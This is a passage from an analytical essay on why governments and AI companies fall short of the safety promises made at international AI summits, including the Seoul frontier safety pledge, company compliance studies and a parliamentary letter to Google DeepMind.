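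Lack of capacity also explains why most signatories have done so little about frontier AI, and it is a simpler explanation than hypocrisy. Most of the governments that endorsed the New Delhi text have no frontier developer to restrain. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.

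Before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. This could mean that governments are willing to act but lack staff and equipment. It could equally mean that they want an AI industry of their own, because in both cases they would ask for the same computers and training.

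If ignorance was the main obstacle, though, cooperation should have deepened as governments learned more. Between the Bletchley and Paris summits, they gained safety institutes, a joint testing exercise and a report by about 100 scientists. Yet they then removed the promise of monitoring from the Paris draft and gave safety one short paragraph.

Velasco and colleagues suggest that differences in expertise partly explain the gap. Later hosts might have less expertise in advanced AI safety than the first hosts did, so knowledge could grow in the institutes without reaching the officials who ran the next summit. But the Paris organisers had the scientific report and chose to give it little prominence. The UN panel also warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, so a government that waits for certainty is choosing to accept some of the risk.

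### The text as a by-product

A summit's host gets several days of press coverage, visits from the heads of the largest technology companies, and a stage for announcing investments. It also has to publish a declaration at the end. If the host cares mainly about the rest of the event, it will want a text that many governments can endorse and that offends no important guests. The declaration would then involve little hypocrisy, because its main sponsor never gave it much thought.

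Every host has had commercial interests to promote. Britain had wanted since 2021 to become "a global AI superpower". In the UK Parliament statement on Bletchley, ministers claimed that the summit had established the country as a global leader on AI safety, then described a £100 million fund for AI in the life sciences and £118 million for AI skills. At the Paris summit, banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", as RUSI reported, while President Macron courted investors.

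France did much the same at the G7 summit it hosted in June 2026, where AI executives joined the leaders for a working lunch. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented and trace the strategy back to Paris. Only the month before, ministers had updated the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, the G7's own reporting scheme for AI, but the leaders' texts did not mention it.

The most suggestive evidence is that the Paris summit's programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks by then, according to RUSI. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluator METR, includes six signatories that have published no framework. One is Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, so a public review in Paris would have embarrassed the host's national champion. No published document shows that the organisers avoided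 a review for this reason, and a review would also have embarrassed companies from China, the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

This explanation fits hosts much better than guests. It does not explain why dozens of governments with nothing to sell endorsed the texts, or predict what they would do afterwards. It also gives too little weight to how much some people cared about the wording. A host interested only in pleasing its most valuable guest would have deleted the words that the United States had reportedly objected to, but the Paris organisers kept them and did not get an American signature.

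### How words can bind later

The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig described in 2001 how a government's words can trap it. After the Cold War, Germany and Britain wanted the European Union to admit the former communist countries of central and eastern Europe. France, Spain and others expected to lose money or influence, and each had a veto. But for decades they had all described European integration as a project open to every European democracy. Supporters of enlargement reminded them of this. The opponents could not reject the principle without losing credibility, so they gave way, and accession talks began in 1998.

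Schimmelfennig called this rhetorical entrapment. It can work without persuading the opponents, who may dislike the policy as much as before but can no longer find a respectable argument against it. It does require that they care about their credibility and that the promise is clear enough to quote.

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, who study corporate communication, made a more hopeful argument in 2013 about aspirational talk, in which a company announces ideals that it does not yet meet. Such talk gives staff and critics a standard to appeal to, and managers who keep repeating an ideal may begin to organise their work around it. If the public insisted that companies say only what they already do, companies would promise less and have less reason to improve. Brunsson expected talk to compensate for contrary action, whereas Christensen and his co-authors thought it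 could help bring about matching action, though they did not claim that it always would.

Catherine Weaver was less optimistic in *Hypocrisy Trap*, her 2008 book on the World Bank. She argued that the Bank survives by telling donors, borrowers and campaigners different things. When critics expose the inconsistency, the Bank's leaders announce reforms to restore its credibility. But the same conflicting demands and staff habits obstruct the reforms, and the Bank ends up with new promises that it does not keep.

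These accounts disagree about what happens once the gap is exposed. Schimmelfennig would expect conduct to move towards the promise, at least where the accused value their credibility, while Weaver would expect another promise. The accused could also lower the promise to match their conduct. The governments' declarations are too vague to show which of these is right, but the companies made a more definite pledge at Seoul.

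### The companies' pledge

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the pledge and lists its first sixteen signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax had also joined by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

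Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. In it, the company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how it had chosen them, and state what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model. In paragraph VIII, the signatories also promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part in assessing their models. Each company had therefore promised to produce, by the Paris summit, its own version of what the ministers in W3 only hoped to propose jointly.

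The pledge had loopholes that let companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", withhold sensitive commercial information, and change their approach if they published their reasons. Sunak nevertheless said the commitments would "ensure" transparency and accountability, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### How well the companies complied

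Reviewers began checking compliance as soon as the deadline passed. On 19 February, the Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, announced that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the pledge. A campaigner for the group said that companies should not gain "the reputational benefits of safety promises" without keeping those promises.

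The simplest measure is whether a framework exists. METR lists twelve. Of the other signatories, six have none, IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed, including all three Chinese ones. But Chinese companies did not reject the language of the pledge. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen others signed domestic commitments that closely resembled it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

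The frameworks that do exist commit companies to less than their length suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development.

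Those criteria are demanding for such a young industry. But a company that copied the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54 per cent, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low marks. The scores also cover only what companies wrote. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that it often remains unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews.

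In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues did score companies' public behaviour against a related pledge, the 2023 commitments to the Biden administration. Companies averaged 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17 per cent. The rubric differs from that of Stelling and colleagues, so the two sets of scores cannot be compared directly.

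Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found that the frameworks became less strict over time, which is the opposite of what we would expect if talk gradually binds those who talk. He traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions and judged which changes were material, meaning that they altered what a company was bound to do. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. He then read each company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. These accounts omitted or only partly identified 64 per cent of the material changes by a strict standard, and 30 per cent by a lenient one that counts a vague mention as disclosure.

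Companies also failed to clearly disclose 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment, against 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. Zhu used this difference to compare two explanations. The first is that the people who write the list of changes in a large organisation may not know about all of them, but this should hide good and bad changes alike. The second is decoupling, as Meyer and Rowan and Brunsson describe it, which would explain why the unfavourable changes were less visible. The result calls for some caution because only seven companies had published more than one labelled version, and a language model did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, with no second human coder.

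Anthropic made its largest retreat openly. In February 2026 it dropped a commitment from its original policy of September 2023 to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report its argument that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Anthropic also said that the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

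That incentive resembles Weaver's trap, because a strict promise gave the company a reason to describe its models in a way that avoided testing the promise. Anthropic escaped by weakening the promise. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the overall risk of its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a commitment the company would not have honoured, though they still worried that competitors would treat it as an excuse. Christensen and his co-authors might add that a more honest policy leaves critics with less to demand.

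### Parliamentarians write to Google

The best-documented attempt to enforce the Seoul pledge concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, gives the dates in its timeline *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about safety tests. On 3 April a Google manager explained that the release was "experimental". Journalists then asked whether the British institute had tested the model, and Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had not answered. Google published a short safety report on 16 April that did not mention outside testers. Twelve days later it said that outside testers had been involved, but did not name them.

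On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories came from the national parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and three more have since signed. The letter quoted paragraph VIII and demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and state for each release which outsiders had tested the model and when.

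Schimmelfennig's theory fits Google's reply quite well. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that a spokesperson insisted the company was fulfilling the pledge and said the British institute had tested Gemini 2.5. Google did not dismiss the pledge as voluntary and therefore unimportant. In April the company had declined to say whether the institute had tested the model. Google also acknowledged that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

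The exchange also showed how a company can accept a promise but dispute whether it applies. Google had called its model experimental. Nolan adds that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul pledge covers only frontier models.

### Did the pressure change anything?

Google's disclosure improved in the following months. In November 2025, it released Gemini 3 Pro and published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which gives test results for five kinds of risk and describes what unnamed outside testers found on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In December, Isaac and Larter named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as partners in testing Google's models, including Gemini 3. That met part of the letter's third demand. Google does not appear to have published a timetable or adopted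 the letter's definition of deployment.

The letter may not be why Google disclosed more. By then the EU had a code of practice that requires companies to give regulators their safety frameworks, and California had passed a law that requires large developers to publish theirs, so Google had legal as well as reputational reasons to do so. The summits may also have mattered. Google DeepMind dates the first version of its framework to 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, and the second to 4 February 2025, six days before Paris. These dates suggest that public deadlines help get such documents finished.

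The pressure therefore probably changed what Google disclosed, though it is uncertain how much. No public evidence shows that it made Google delay a release, withhold a model or send one to the British institute earlier. Other companies felt less pressure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a review of AI governance, rates the accountability of such pledges as failing and observes that OpenAI's decision in 2024 to dissolve a major safety team triggered no accountability mechanism.

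Legislators have done more than campaigners to make the promises binding. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues warn that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. According to Velasco and colleagues, the EU's code built on the summit commitments. In this case a voluntary pledge helped prepare binding rules, which is more than Floridi expected of the governments' own texts. Anthropic had published its policy before Bletchley, however, so the summits were not the only cause. A company can also still weaken its framework because, as Zhu points out, neither law requires it to list every change.

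Meanwhile the promises have grown again. In September 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same commitment, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). This goes well beyond paragraph VIII, which a company could satisfy by explaining that outsiders had no part in its tests. Christensen and his co-authors would see ideals becoming more ambitious, while Weaver would see a new promise following a failure. Which explanation fits better will depend on whether evaluators can publish findings that the companies dislike.

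It is doubtful how far any of this applies to governments. The companies' pledge had named signatories, a deadline and numbered paragraphs that a critic could quote. Apart from W3, the governments' declarations contain little that is so specific, and no comparable letter appears to have held ministers to W3. The 60 parliamentarians who held Google to a promise made at Seoul did not ask in their letter what had become of their own government's. Enriquez (2026), in *Governing AI Beyond the Hype*, welcomed the New Delhi declaration but cautioned that it rests on voluntary frameworks, which are hard to turn into lasting mechanisms.

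### What each explanation predicts

More than one explanation can be true of the same government. The explanations differ most in their predictions for each stage of a declaration's life. A tick in the table marks a prediction that can already be tested, at least in part, against published evidence. It does not mean that the prediction is correct. Most predictions about drafting have no tick because they depend on what negotiators wanted, and the records that would show this are usually closed. Reactions to exposure are easier to observe, but so far critics have exposed companies more often than governments.

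| Explanation | Drafting | Signing | Follow-up | Reaction to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organized hypocrisy | Officials add passages to satisfy critics of a policy they mean to pursue | ✓ Governments sign while pursuing contrary policies | ✓ They go on affirming the norm and acting against it | ✓ They reaffirm the norm and change little |
| Face-saving | Sceptics work in private to weaken the text | ✓ Sceptics sign rather than refuse openly | ✓ Governments comply with a text that requires little | ✓ They point to their compliance |
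| Ritual | ✓ Hosts keep a closing text even when the subject changes | ✓ Hosts value the number of names above the content | ✓ The next summit takes place, with little attention to the last text | Officials defend the meeting and show little concern about its results |
| Change of government | ✓ A country's position shifts after an election | ✓ New leaders refuse texts like those their predecessors signed | ✓ Governments that stay in office keep their promises better | ✓ New leaders disown the old text |
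| Sincere but limited cooperation | Negotiators stay vague where the science is unsettled | Governments promise what they expect to be able to do | ✓ Action grows with knowledge, money and staff | ✓ Governments admit the shortfall and ask for time or help |
| Promotion of the host's industry | Hosts remove wording that would trouble investors or their own companies | ✓ Hosts seek as many names as possible | ✓ Hosts follow up investments more closely than promises | ✓ Hosts answer with investment figures |
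| Talk that later binds | Reluctant parties resist wording that critics could quote | Reluctant parties accept words that they think harmless | ✓ Critics quote the text and legislators build on it | ✓ The accused reaffirm the promise and move towards it |
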